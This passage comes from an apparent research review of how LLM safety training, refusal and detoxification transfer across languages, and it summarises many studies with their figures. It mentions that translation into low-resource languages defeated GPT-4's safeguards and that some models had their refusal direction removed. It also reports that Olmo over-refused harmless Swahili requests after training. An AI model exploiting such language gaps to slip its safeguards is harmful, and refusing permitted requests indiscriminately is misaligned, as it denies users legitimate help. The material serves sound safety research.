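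How well a model connects a language's words to these shared concepts depends on how much of the training data is in that language. EuroLLM translated Spanish and French, with about 6% of the data each, better than Estonian and Finnish, with about 1% each. Its developers left Swahili, Welsh and Cantonese out of the data. The model mostly failed on Swahili and Welsh but translated Cantonese fairly well, probably because Cantonese resembles Mandarin. A model can therefore apply much of what it learns in other languages to a given language, but only once it can connect that language's words to the shared concepts.

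### Whether the shared space is English

The logit lens results led some researchers to conclude that models translate a question into English, reason in English and translate the answer back. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) cites further support for this view, including a study in which inserting English representations improved a model's performance in other languages. If this view is right, a model relies on an internal translation step for every other language and might miss whatever is lost in that step.

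The main evidence against the idea that shared representations depend on English comes from models trained on different mixes of languages. Wu and colleagues found the reverse of Llama's pattern in Baichuan-2, a model trained mostly on Chinese. When it processed English, its middle layers were closer to Chinese words. BLOOM, whose training data was more balanced, showed no clear tendency towards one language, and its middle layers mostly decoded into symbols with no obvious meaning. Translations still had similar activations in BLOOM, so a model can represent meaning similarly across languages without a dominant one. Harrasse and colleagues trained a model on only French, German, Arabic and Chinese, and its middle layers were just as multilingual as those of models whose training data included English.

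The apparent language of an activation also depends on how researchers measure it. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) applied several methods to the same activations. The logit lens converts an activation into the words it would produce. A second method fits a cluster to each language's activations and matches each new activation to the closest cluster. The logit lens made the middle layers look considerably more English, especially in models with moderate multilingual ability such as Llama 3.1. The clusters showed languages mixing earlier and gave English less weight. A third method, the tuned lens, adds a correction trained to predict the model's final output, and it favoured the language of the task. Wendler and colleagues had avoided the tuned lens because this training could hide any intermediate use of English.

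These findings are compatible if the middle layers represent meaning in a form that several languages share, and that form lies closer to the words of the dominant language. Wendler and colleagues reached roughly this conclusion. Most of what the middle activations contained had little to do with choosing the next word, so they described the model as working in concepts with a bias towards English. Anthropic's researchers also found multilingual features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but these had stronger direct links to English output, as if English were the default. Such a bias would fit the geometry account of the safety gap, since it could shift the representations of requests in languages distant from English.

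### Facts that stay in one language

Shared concepts do not guarantee shared knowledge. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, invented 2,048 facts, such as that a company named Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles, and inserted them into the training text of new bilingual models. Each fact appeared 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language, in varied wording. The researchers then tested the models with multiple-choice questions and estimated how much each appearance had helped:

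$$\text{acc}_A = \alpha + \beta_A N_A + \beta_B N_B + \varepsilon.$$

Here $\text{acc}_A$ is the accuracy of answers in language A, $N_A$ and $N_B$ count a fact's appearances in each language, and $\varepsilon$ is the error. The ratio $\beta_B/\beta_A$ measures how much an appearance in language B helps, relative to one in language A, the language of the question. It would be 100% if language made no difference. Averaged over both directions, it was 0.9% for English and Arabic in a model with 360 million parameters, so a fact had to appear about 110 times in the other language to help as much as one appearance in the language of the question. The ratio was 1.9% for English and Russian, and 5.9% in a model with 7 billion parameters.

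To find the cause, Gaber and colleagues trained models on two copies of English that were identical except that the second used its own set of tokens. Even then, the ratio was −2.6% in the small model and −1.5% in the large one, which the researchers read as no transfer of facts between the copies. The model had learned the same structure twice, and a simple mathematical transformation could largely line up the two sets of token representations, but the model had not learned which tokens matched. When the researchers forced each pair of matching tokens to share half of their representation, the ratio rose to 82.7%. Replacing Arabic words one by one with English counterparts raised the ratio for real Arabic to as much as 12.6%.

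This result doesn't fit well with the simple idea that limited capacity pushes a model to share everything. The bilingual models did predict text slightly better than models trained on only one language's half of the data, so something useful transferred between the languages, but it wasn't facts. Facts may not have transferred because the model associates a fact with the tokens of a name, and the Arabic spelling of that name doesn't trigger the same association. The tiny percentages may not apply to commercial models, which train for much longer and on many more languages.

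Other set-ups show larger effects. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) removed every Persian mention of certain people and things from a model's further training, so that it could learn about them only from English. The model had a transfer score of 39.9% in Persian, which suggests that some of the knowledge transferred but most did not. *Assessing Cross-lingual Knowledge Conductivity in LLMs* (Lasik, Dušek and Lango, 2026) also reports that much of what models learn from English sources can't be retrieved in other languages, including well-resourced ones such as French, Japanese and Polish.

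A model that fails to recall a fact when asked in one language may still have learned it. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) prompted models to approach a question through other languages, which improved knowledge transfer by up to 21% over asking in the original language alone. Even when a model answers correctly in two languages, it may have learned the fact separately in each rather than sharing it between them. *Skill Issue* (2026) cites studies in which this was often the case, and contrasts facts with basic linguistic skills, which even small models learn easily.

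### Test scores by language

Despite these failures, the best models now score almost as well in many languages as in English. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* lists results on Global-MMLU, a version of the MMLU exam in 42 languages. The table shows each Claude model's score in seven of these languages as a percentage of its English score.

| Model | Spanish | Chinese | Arabic | Hindi | Bengali | Swahili | Yoruba |
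|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 99.4 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 98.5 |
| Opus 5.5 | 99.3 | 99.3 | 99.3 | 99.2 | 98.6 | 98.3 | 96.3 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 99.0 | 98.5 | 98.3 | 98.5 | 97.2 | 96.9 | 93.6 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 98.1 | 97.7 | 96.6 | 96.6 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 87.0 |

The loss is larger for smaller models and for languages with less training data. Anthropic previously reported much lower Yoruba scores for older models, from 46.1% to 78.9% of their English scores, but it used a different translation of the exam, so not all of the difference is progress. Percentages like these also make weak results look better than they are, because a model can get some answers right by guessing. For example, if a model scored 90% in English, 87% of that would be 78.3%. Guessing alone would give 25%, so the model would have kept about 82% of its advantage over guessing. The models that Aziz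 and colleagues tested in Yoruba and three other low-resource languages kept almost none of that advantage.

Faults in a multilingual test can make a model look weaker in some languages than it is. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, examined MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems in English and ten other languages. GPT-5 initially scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French. Part of the difference came from mistranslated questions, and part from a scoring program that misread French numbers, which use a decimal comma. With both problems corrected, the scores were 99.6% and 98.4%, a difference of three questions. The score of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, rose from 45.2% to 91.2% in Bengali, mainly because the corrected program recognised Bengali numerals.

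The correction may have gone slightly too far, because the researchers looked for bad translations among the questions that most strong models had failed and revised them until models could solve them, which tends to remove real failures too. Smaller models still had clear gaps on the corrected test. OpenAI's open model GPT OSS 20B scored 99.6% in English and 81.2% in Swahili, a drop similar to the largest that Al Sahili and colleagues found in small open models. So mathematical ability transfers almost completely in the best models and less well in small ones.

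### Understanding a request and writing the answer

A multiple-choice exam requires a model to read Yoruba but not to write it. Writing is harder because the model has to turn a meaning into correct words and grammar, which it can learn only from text in that language. In the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026), Gemini 2.0 sorted texts by topic in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic about as well as in English, but models had much more difficulty translating into African languages. *Nsanku* (2026) tested 19 models on translation for Ghanaian languages, and the best model averaged 26.88 points while the median model averaged about 13.67. These scores are a rough guide to how well the models write, because they depend partly on the reference translations, which are scriptural and vary in quality.

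Longer answers give more opportunities for failure. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) asked four models to reason step by step before answering. The models produced valid reasoning and an answer for 97% of the English questions but only 35% of the Yoruba ones. A model may therefore understand a request in Yoruba but be unable to write a coherent explanation.

Harrasse and colleagues found several reasons why their models sometimes succeeded in English but failed on the same input in another language. The late-layer features that produce words in that language were often only weakly active, and groups of middle-layer features were weak as well. Further training strengthened these features and improved the output. The models also split Arabic words into small tokens, so the first few layers were taken up with putting the words back together.

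A model's weak writing in a language with little training data can explain why its harmful answers are useless. It explains much less well why the model fails to refuse, because a refusal can be a single stock sentence, and a model that can write several paragraphs of instructions in Zulu can also write that it won't help.

### What sharing predicts for refusals

Whether a refusal learned in English carries over to Zulu should depend on where in the network safety training takes effect. Suppose training links the decision to refuse more strongly to middle-layer features for a dangerous subject, such as explosives. A Zulu request that activates those features should then lead to a refusal, even if the model has never seen a refusal in Zulu. This is the reasoning behind attempts to apply safety training at the layers organised by meaning.

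If training instead ties refusal to features that respond to English wording, the model will answer the Zulu request however well it understands it. Refusal could also fail to transfer because of features near the model's output. Training on English refusals might mainly strengthen the features that produce an opening such as "I'm sorry", without creating a more general tendency to decline. The invented facts show that such failures are possible, since most of them stayed tied to the language in which the models had read them, even though the models had learned both languages.

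In a middle case, refusal depends on shared features, but a Zulu request activates them only weakly. This could impair refusing more than answering, because a rough idea of the subject may be enough for some kind of answer, while a refusal may need a signal above a certain strength.

If refusal depends on English wording, a model whose safety training was entirely in English should have large safety gaps in both French and Zulu, even though it knows French far better. If refusal depends on features shared across languages, French should be nearly as safe as English, and the gap should be wider in languages less connected to those features. Larger models share more between languages, so refusals attached to shared features should work better in other languages as model size increases. Refusals attached to English wording would not, even as the model's ability in those languages improved, so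 a larger model would give more useful answers to the harmful requests it failed to refuse.

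## What transfers when a model is trained only in English

Researchers can test these predictions by giving a model all its later training in English and then using it in other languages. They have done this with several behaviours besides refusal, and most carry over fairly well. Refusal can weaken more than most of them do, so the safety gap needs its own explanation.

### Following instructions and rating replies

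Chirkova and Nikoulina (2024), in *Zero-shot cross-lingual transfer in instruction tuning of large language models*, trained the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on 15,000 English instructions and answers. Human raters then scored its replies to instructions in English, French, Portuguese and Russian from 0 to 2. Helpfulness averaged 1.77 in English and 1.35 in the other three languages. The model nearly always replied in the right language (1.87) and wrote fluently (1.81), so it had learned to follow instructions in languages that were not in its instruction data. But factual accuracy fell from 1.80 in English to 1.46 in the other languages. Adding translated training examples made the model reply in the right language more often but did not make it more accurate.

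The amount of English training mattered. After only 1,000 examples, helpfulness was still 1.60 in English but 0.94 in other languages, because the model often switched to English or wrote incoherently. A small English dataset can therefore teach a behaviour well in English but poorly in others.

Instruction tuning can also transfer from a language other than English. *Deep Exploration of Cross-Lingual Zero-Shot Generalization in Instruction Tuning* (2024) reports that tuning in Korean improved English performance by an average of 20.7% over the baseline, and tuning in English improved Korean performance by an average of 13.6%. These gains were comparable to those from tuning in the language being tested.

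Preference tuning for general quality also transfers, but a mixture of languages works better than English alone. In *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024) tuned Aya 23, a model that covers 23 languages, and had GPT-4 compare its replies with the original model's. After training on 50,000 English prompts, the tuned model won 46.3% of comparisons in languages left out of training. With 50,000 prompts spread over five languages, it won 54.9%. GPT-4 could also declare a tie, so a win rate below 50% can still be an improvement, and they conclude that English-only training did improve the other languages. Both runs used the same number of prompts, so the further gain came from the variety of languages, not extra data.

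Reward models also transfer across languages. In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on human ratings in one language and used them to improve a model's summaries or conversation in another. People preferred the improved model's output to the original's in up to just over 70% of cases. In summarisation, an AI judge preferred it 58.8% of the time on average, compared with 57.5% when the researchers translated the ratings first. A reward model from another language sometimes worked better than one from the same language, probably because reward models learn to favour particular words, which a model writing in the same language can learn to exploit. The results show that a model can learn a standard in one language and apply it in another, although these reward models judged quality, not harm.

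### How English training reduced toxic text in 17 languages

Yong and Bach helped show in 2023 that translation could defeat GPT-4's safeguards. A year later, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) reported much more successful transfer in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*. They studied detoxification, which makes a model less likely to produce insults, threats and obscenities. They gave models the start of an offensive text and measured the toxicity of the continuation, so the test did not require the models to refuse anything.

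They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse replies without a separate reward model. It minimises the same loss as the reward model described earlier, but replaces the score $r(x,y)$ with

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model now gives to reply $y$, $\pi_0$ is the probability before training, and $\beta$ controls how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. Training therefore raises the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one.

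The training data were 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation. For the test, each model was given about 1,000 prompts in each of 17 languages and wrote 25 short continuations per prompt. Perspective, an automatic toxicity classifier, scored the continuations. The table shows the chance that at least one of a prompt's 25 continuations was toxic, averaged over the languages.

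| Model | Before English DPO (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT, 1.3 billion parameters | 46.8 | 3.9 |
| BLOOM, 1.7 billion | 45.6 | 6.3 |
| BLOOM, 7.1 billion | 49.2 | 14.5 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 55.5 | 21.4 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 64.2 | 20.1 |
| Aya 23, 8 billion | 56.8 | 23.2 |

The larger models improved less, but their size may not be the reason. The researchers adjusted all the parameters in the two smallest models but, to save computing power, less than 2% of those in the models with seven billion or more. All six models also wrote somewhat less fluently afterwards.

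To explain the transfer, Li and colleagues examined the neurons in mGPT. A neuron here is a small unit that checks an activation $x$ for one pattern, $k_j$, and adds a fixed list of numbers, $v_j$, in proportion to how well the pattern matches:

$$\text{output}(x) = \sum_j \phi(k_j \cdot x)\, v_j,$$

where $\phi$ is a function that mostly suppresses poor matches. The pattern $k_j$ determines which inputs switch the neuron on, and $v_j$ determines which words it then makes more likely.

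The researchers trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic English comments from mGPT's activations. They then picked the 100 of mGPT's 196,608 neurons whose $v_j$ pointed most nearly in the classifier's toxic direction. Thirty-six of these were active when the model continued toxic English prompts. Many of the 36 worked in several languages. One made sexual words more likely in English, Spanish, Russian and other languages.

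Changing the activity of these neurons directly confirmed that they influence the output. Turning all 36 down cut average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032, on a scale from 0 to 1. Turning up just four of them made mGPT complete "I want to" obscenely in English, Chinese, French and Spanish. The English DPO training had reduced the activity of the 36 neurons in all the languages, which explains how it could make text less toxic in languages that weren't in the training data.

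Detoxification still worked better in some languages than in others. Li and colleagues predicted the differences by testing how often they could find a sentence's English translation from its activations alone. In mGPT, this retrieval accuracy correlated at 0.73 with the reduction in toxicity, so it accounted for about half of the variation between languages. The reduction was smallest in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, the four languages with the least text in mGPT's pretraining data. Li and colleagues could not test languages such as Zulu and Yoruba, where refusals fail most often, because Perspective does not support them.

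The mechanism also suggests why detoxification might transfer more easily than refusal. The neurons that English training suppresses also help produce toxic words in other languages. If a language is only weakly connected to these neurons, training has less effect on it, but the neurons also produce less toxic text in it. Refusal has no such balance, because a weak connection may impair the model's ability to refuse more than its ability to answer.

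### Where detoxification fails

Later results depend heavily on the training method. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*, trained four instruction-tuned models in English and tested toxicity in 17 languages. DPO lowered toxicity in every model, in English and on average in the other languages. Supervised fine-tuning raised it, even when they used only the preferred continuations from the DPO data, so the choice of text was not the cause. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model only on good examples and never shows it what to avoid, which may leave the neurons that produce toxic text largely unchanged.

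English training could also make a model write less well in other languages, or stop using them. For example, a detoxified Llama 3.1 continued a German prompt in a different language, without toxicity. Switching languages doesn't explain the whole drop in toxicity, because the researchers counted toxicity only in text in the prompt's language, and the two Aya models became less toxic without switching more often, though they did become less fluent.

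Neplenbroek and colleagues found that similarity between the activations for English sentences and their translations predicted transfer for Gemma 2 but not for the other models. A language's share of Common Crawl predicted transfer better, with moderate correlations in every model family except Aya. Similarity tends to be higher for languages with a larger share.

Beniwal, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking mBad!*, had mixed results with supervised fine-tuning on 300 harmless sentences in one language. For the model Aya Expanse, the average toxicity score across seven test languages started at 23.05. Training in Spanish lowered it by 10.41 and training in German by 9.31, but training in English raised it by 1.97 and training in Hindi by 9.57. English training also raised toxicity in English, by 1.41, so the result is little evidence of whether a successful reduction in English would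 have transferred to other languages.

Safety training can transfer unreliably even to a language with plenty of text. In *AI Safety Lost in Translation*, Wu and Brandao (2026) fine-tuned small Qwen, Llama and Gemma models in English alone or in English and Italian. Most of the models were less safe in Italian. English-only training sometimes failed to improve safety in Italian and made some models worse. Bilingual training wasn't reliable either, as it repeatedly did worse than other methods. Carefully written instructions in the prompt generally helped. Like Beniwal and colleagues, Wu and Brandao used supervised fine-tuning, so the method may again be part of the problem.

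### Retraining refusals in different languages

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani ran the most direct test of refusal in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026). They took versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters in which other developers had disabled refusal by removing the refusal direction. They then used DPO to teach the models to refuse again, training them on RefusEU, a dataset that pairs harmful requests with a refusal and a compliant answer in 12 European languages.

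The high-resource group is English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese. The low-resource group is Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian, though all six have far more text than Zulu or Yoruba. The table gives each group's average harmful compliance rate on 1,400 test requests per language.

| Model or training data | Training examples | 8B, high-resource (%) | 8B, low-resource (%) | 70B, high-resource (%) | 70B, low-resource (%) |
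|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's original model | – | 2.02 | 18.49 | 1.61 | 4.42 |
| Refusal disabled | – | 59.77 | 58.99 | 67.17 | 68.69 |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.76 | 3.29 | 1.17 | 9.06 |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 2.56 | 3.85 | 0.59 | 5.18 |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.36 | 2.89 | 1.17 | 2.86 |
| All 12, balanced | 34,668 | 1.06 | 5.98 | 0.17 | 0.77 |

Given 1,000 harmful requests in each language group, the 70B model with refusal disabled would answer about 672 harmfully in the high-resource group and 687 in the low-resource group. After English-only training, it would answer about 12 and 91 harmfully, respectively. The training removed 98% of harmful compliance in the first group and 87% in the second, so most of the effect transferred. But the remaining rate is nearly eight times higher in the low-resource group, which leaves a large gap in protection between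 the two groups of users.

Ratios can look dramatic when rates are close to zero, so a third comparison uses the logarithm of the odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which expresses a probability $p$ in the same kind of units as difficulty in the item response model. On this scale, English-only training moved the high-resource group by 5.2 units and the low-resource group by 3.1, about three fifths as much.

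Compliance rates also vary widely within the groups. After English-only training, the 70B model complied with 2.12% of harmful requests in Polish and 3.19% in Czech, less than the 3.65% in Italian. The low-resource average is high mainly because of Slovak, at 13.54%, and Slovenian, at 19.80%. Balanced training cut these two rates to 0.71% and 1.47%.

English examples restored most refusals in 11 other languages, which suggests that refusals depend partly on features shared across languages rather than entirely on English wording. Some languages may connect to these features more weakly. Several weaknesses in the experiment make this conclusion less certain.

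### What else could explain the RefusEU results

The balanced dataset had twelve times as many examples as the English one, so its advantage in the 70B model could come from the extra data, the extra languages or both. Training on six high-resource languages instead of English alone used six times as much data and cut harmful compliance in the low-resource languages from 9.06% to 5.18%, even though the training data included no examples in them. Training on all 12 languages only doubled the data again but cut the rate to 0.77%. Adding low-resource examples therefore probably helped, but training on 34,668 English examples would have been a cleaner comparison.

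Meta had also already given the models safety training. Removing the refusal direction disables refusal but doesn't necessarily erase everything else that training taught, so the new training may have repaired an old behaviour instead of teaching a new one. The eight languages Meta officially supports for Llama 3.1 include all six in the high-resource group and none in the low-resource group, so the difference between the groups might partly reflect Meta's earlier training. A model that had never learned to refuse in any language would give a better test.

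For the 8B model, balanced data had no advantage in the low-resource languages, where harmful compliance was 5.98% after balanced training and 3.29% after English-only training. The 70B model's rate after English-only training was higher, at 9.06%, which seems to contradict the prediction that refusals transfer better in larger models. However, after English-only training, the 8B model answered low-resource prompts in the right language only about half of the time, while the 70B model almost always did. The 8B model did this least often in Slovak, at 23.4% of replies.

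An English refusal still protects against a harmful Slovak request. But if the smaller model refuses mainly by switching to English, its low harmful compliance rate shows that it can detect harm in Slovak, but not that it has learned to refuse in that language. Krasnodębska and colleagues note that making small models keep to the prompt's language can reduce their safety. Switching can't fully explain the low rates, because after training on every language except English, the 8B model used the right language in about 70% of low-resource replies and had a harmful compliance rate of only 2.89%.

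The researchers also trained a separate copy of the 8B model in each language, using equal amounts of data. Training in English worked best, leaving an average harmful compliance rate of 2.52% across all 12 languages, followed by French at 3.48%. Latvian was the worst, at 20.83%. For seven of the other 11 languages, training in English worked better than training in the language itself. Transfer was also asymmetric. Training in English left a rate of 6.16% in Latvian, while training in Latvian left a rate of 35% in English.

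Part of English's advantage may come from better training examples. DPO needs a clear contrast between the two replies in each example. In a manual check of 100 examples per language, the reply that the model should learn to avoid was dangerous in 93 English examples but only 63 Latvian ones. French also had only 63, yet it was the second-best training language. English's large share of pretraining data could also help, if refusals learned in English rely on better-developed features.

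Small differences in the results are not reliable. Krasnodębska and colleagues give two different harmful compliance rates for the original 8B model in Polish, 2.25% in one table and 13.21% in another. They also generated the requests separately in each language, so the comparisons between languages use similar but not identical requests. The large gap between Slovenian and English in the 70B model is harder to dismiss than a difference of two or three points between training mixtures.

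The experiment also does not show whether the models learned to refuse only harmful requests. The training data and the main safety test contained no other kind. Scores on Global-MMLU barely changed, but a multiple-choice exam is a poor test of whether a model refuses too much. On a small set of ordinary writing tasks, the 70B model's correctness score in low-resource languages fell from 4.15 out of 5 to 3.48 after English-only training and to 3.31 after balanced training. Unnecessary refusals might have contributed to these drops.

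The training data in *How I Aligned Your Model* avoids this problem by including harmless requests that closely resemble the harmful ones. Supervised fine-tuning on data covering 44 languages cut Llama-3.1-8B's harmful compliance rate on translated HarmBench requests from 15.9% to 1.7%. It also raised refusals of the matched harmless requests from 4.5% to 14.1%, but DPO then lowered those refusals to 5.3%, with harmful compliance at 2.0%. The paper also reports that safety improved almost as much in languages missing from the training data as in those included. Dang and colleagues also found that training on many languages helped languages left out of the data, in their work on general preferences. In Llama 2, by contrast, evenly translated safety data did little for low-resource languages.

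## Unequal training data as the cause

Languages with little pretraining text tend to have few safety examples too, but the shortage of safety examples is much easier to fix. A translation program can quickly turn English refusals into Yoruba, but it can't easily supply the books, news and conversations from which a model would learn Yoruba well.

### How much data is missing

Developers rarely publish the mix of languages in their pretraining text, so Aziz and colleagues, like Deng and colleagues, classify languages by their share of Common Crawl. That share can differ greatly from a language's share of a particular model's training text. Chinese is high-resource by its share of Common Crawl, but Llama 2's training text contained barely enough Chinese for it not to count as low-resource.

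Figures for safety training data are even harder to find, but research papers give some idea. In their 2025 survey, Yong and colleagues examined safety papers from the main conferences and workshops on language processing. Of 153 papers from 2024, 118 (77%) studied only English. Chinese, the second most studied language, appeared about a tenth as often as English. The widening gap that the survey describes is in absolute numbers. English-only papers outnumbered the rest by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024, but their share of the total stayed between 73% and 86%. Public test sets were even more skewed towards English. In a 2024 review cited by the survey, every safety test set included English and only two were bilingual, in English and Chinese.

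The supply of safety data has grown since then, mostly through translation. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reports that two guard models, which screen text for harm, now cover 17 and 119 languages. Much of their multilingual data was machine-translated from English. *How I Aligned Your Model* describes how a team in Zurich turned 2,500 English prompts into 1.8 million prompts in 44 languages. About 97,000 of these refer to local groups, events or institutions, which translation alone would miss.

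### Balanced safety data in Llama 2

In *The Language Barrier*, a team from Johns Hopkins University and the University of Pennsylvania tried to separate the effects of the two shortages by removing one. They machine-translated safety training data so that every language had the same amount, then trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on it. If a lack of safety examples caused the gap, this training should have closed it.

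The high-resource languages were English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French. The low-resource ones were Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Urdu and Khalkha Mongolian. The team trained one version by supervised fine-tuning and another by reinforcement learning with a reward model built from the translated preferences. They also tested Meta's official chat model, though Meta has not broken down that model's safety data by language.

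GPT-4 sorted the replies to harmful requests into harmful, harmless and irrelevant. The team then calculated two rates:

$$\text{harmful rate} = \frac{\text{harmful}}{\text{harmful} + \text{harmless}}, \qquad \text{following rate} = 1 - \frac{\text{irrelevant}}{\text{all replies}}.$$

The harmful rate differs from the harmful compliance rate because it leaves out irrelevant replies. A refusal counts as following the instruction, because the model has recognised what the user wants. The table shows both rates, including those for ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with extra multilingual pretraining.

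| Model | Harmful, high-resource (%) | Harmful, low-resource (%) | Following, high-resource (%) | Following, low-resource (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 base model | 77.4 | 80.4 | 33.0 | 24.8 |
| Balanced supervised fine-tuning | 57.4 | 70.6 | 37.8 | 28.2 |
| Balanced reinforcement learning | 66.0 | 78.0 | 33.8 | 23.6 |
| Meta's official chat model | 35.6 | 57.0 | 90.8 | 36.8 |
| ALMA with balanced supervised fine-tuning | 55.0 | 68.2 | 40.0 | 29.8 |

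From similar starting points, balanced supervised fine-tuning lowered the harmful rate by 20.0 points in the high-resource languages but only 9.8 in the low-resource ones. Reinforcement learning lowered it by 11.4 and 2.4 points, and Meta's own training by 41.8 and 23.4. (The paper prints larger drops for the high-resource group, apparently because it subtracted from the low-resource starting figure.)

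The reward model helps explain why reinforcement learning did so little. It picked the better of two replies 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages but 49.4% in low-resource ones, where chance is 50%. In Hausa or Igbo, the model being trained was in effect receiving random rewards. Training on a single low-resource language did not help either, even in that language.

Balanced safety data did not close the gap, so the team attributed it to the shortage of pretraining text. On this account, the base model's limited knowledge of Hausa does not show up in its harmful rate because the model has not yet learned to refuse in any language. That limitation matters once the model is trained on what to refuse.

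One weakness of this argument is that the data was balanced in quantity but probably not in quality, since translation programs also tend to do worse in languages with little text. Garbled Hausa examples could have produced a reward model that performed no better than chance, even if Llama 2 had been good at Hausa.

ALMA is a more direct test because it adds pretraining text and keeps the safety data the same. Its harmful rate in low-resource languages was 68.2%, compared with 70.6% for ordinary Llama 2. But its rate in high-resource languages also fell by 2.4 points, so the gap stayed at 13.2 points. If missing text caused the gap, adding low-resource text should have helped those languages more. The extra text may have contained too little of the five languages to matter, but the result only weakly supports the conclusion the paper draws from it.

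### Where safety transferred better than ability

In the same experiments, the model's instruction following transferred to low-resource languages less well than its safety did, contrary to the usual claim that abilities transfer further. Meta's training raised the instruction-following rate by 57.8 points in high-resource languages but by only 12.0 in low-resource ones, about a fifth as much. The drop in the harmful rate was more than half as large in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones.

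Safety transferred better only when the irrelevant replies are left out, which limits the comparison to requests the model had understood. Multiplying the averages in the table gives rough counts for all replies. Out of 1,000 harmful requests in low-resource languages, the chat model gave about 632 irrelevant replies, 210 harmful ones and 158 harmless ones. In high-resource languages, it gave about 92 irrelevant, 323 harmful and 585 harmless replies. So although its relevant replies were more often harmful in low-resource languages, it gave fewer harmful replies there overall. Harmless replies, as a share of all requests, rose by about 51 points in the high-resource group and 11 in the low-resource group, again about a fifth as much.

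*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) reports a similar problem in Hausa. Every version of the model had a very high refusal rate, including an untuned one that looked safe only because it couldn't write fluent Hausa. The paper concludes that safety training transfers the boundary between safe and unsafe requests more easily than it transfers the language skill needed to apply that boundary well.

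The claim that capabilities generalise further than safety fine-tuning can therefore hold only in languages the model knows well enough to answer in. GPT-4 met that condition in *The Language Barrier*. It gave relevant replies to 65–82% of requests in each low-resource language, and 25–38% of those replies were harmful, compared with at most 2% in any high-resource language.

### Added safety data in newer models

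Newer models mostly do learn refusals in low-resource languages, which suggests that missing pretraining text is no longer the main obstacle. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, training on 44 languages cut Llama-3.1-8B's average harmful compliance rate to about 2%, both in those languages and in 16 others, though the rates for individual languages vary more. The table gives harmful compliance rates before and after training for Apertus-8B, Olmo-3-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

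| Language | In the safety data? | Apertus (%) | Olmo (%) | Llama (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoruba | Yes | 26.7 → 1.2 | 15.7 → 2.6 | 20.4 → 2.4 |
| Swahili | Yes | 13.9 → 1.4 | 20.3 → 1.0 | 16.8 → 2.6 |
| Amharic | Yes | 31.8 → 1.3 | 5.8 → 23.1 | 15.3 → 3.6 |
| Hausa | No | 11.1 → 6.9 | 19.4 → 6.0 | 8.7 → 3.6 |
| Zulu | No | 12.4 → 9.7 | 16.7 → 3.2 | 26.9 → 6.4 |
| Welsh | No | 9.3 → 1.3 | 4.1 → 2.6 | 10.7 → 1.7 |

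Adding Yoruba examples brought the rate in Yoruba below 3% in all three models, as the safety-data explanation predicts. Rates stayed higher in Zulu and Hausa, which had no examples, most clearly in Apertus. But Welsh also had no examples and did almost as well as the trained languages. A language may need its own examples only if it is weakly linked to the languages that have them.

The Llama 2 result therefore does not hold for models in general. The newer models were pretrained on more text, which may be why they can make use of the added refusals. But their fine-tuning also used far more varied prompts, included harmless requests and ended with DPO, so the improvement cannot be attributed to pretraining alone.

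A model can also have a low harmful compliance rate without having learned to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. After training, Olmo refused 45.1% of harmless requests in Swahili, up from 0.3%, so it avoided harmful replies partly by refusing indiscriminately. Llama's refusal rate for such requests barely changed, from 5.8% to 5.6%. Human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked, but mislabelling can't explain a rise of 45 points in one model and none in another. In Amharic, Olmo became much more compliant with harmful requests and refused none of the harmless ones. The training may have taught it to give coherent answers in Amharic without teaching it which requests to refuse.

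In *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026), Miao, Qiu and colleagues applied DPO to Llama-3.1-8B and tested the model on MultiJail. Harmful compliance fell from 20.3% to 3.2% in Chinese and from 52.4% to 15.9% in Korean, but only from 37.8% to 37.1% in Swahili. But the Swahili rate on translated AdvBench prompts fell from 48.6% to 18.2%, so the model had learned to refuse some kinds of Swahili request. *MPO* (2025), a paper on another training method, also found that ordinary preference training tends to favour high-resource languages.

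Changes within one study are more informative than absolute rates, which can differ widely between these studies. *How I Aligned Your Model* reports an average harmful compliance rate of 4.3% for untuned Llama-3.1-8B on the Bengali, Swahili and Javanese MultiJail prompts. Miao and colleagues report 49.5% in Bengali and 37.8% in Swahili for the same model and prompts. The studies used different AI judges, which probably explains much of the difference.

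### Plenty of text but no safety examples

The opposite case would be a language with plenty of training text but no safety training. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) came close to this in *Who Pays More for Safety?*. They trained two copies of the base model Qwen3-8B on 60,000 ordinary instructions, split equally across six languages. One copy also received 20,000 English safety examples, and the other received 20,000 more ordinary instructions. Their training was otherwise the same, so differences in their behaviour come from those last 20,000 examples.

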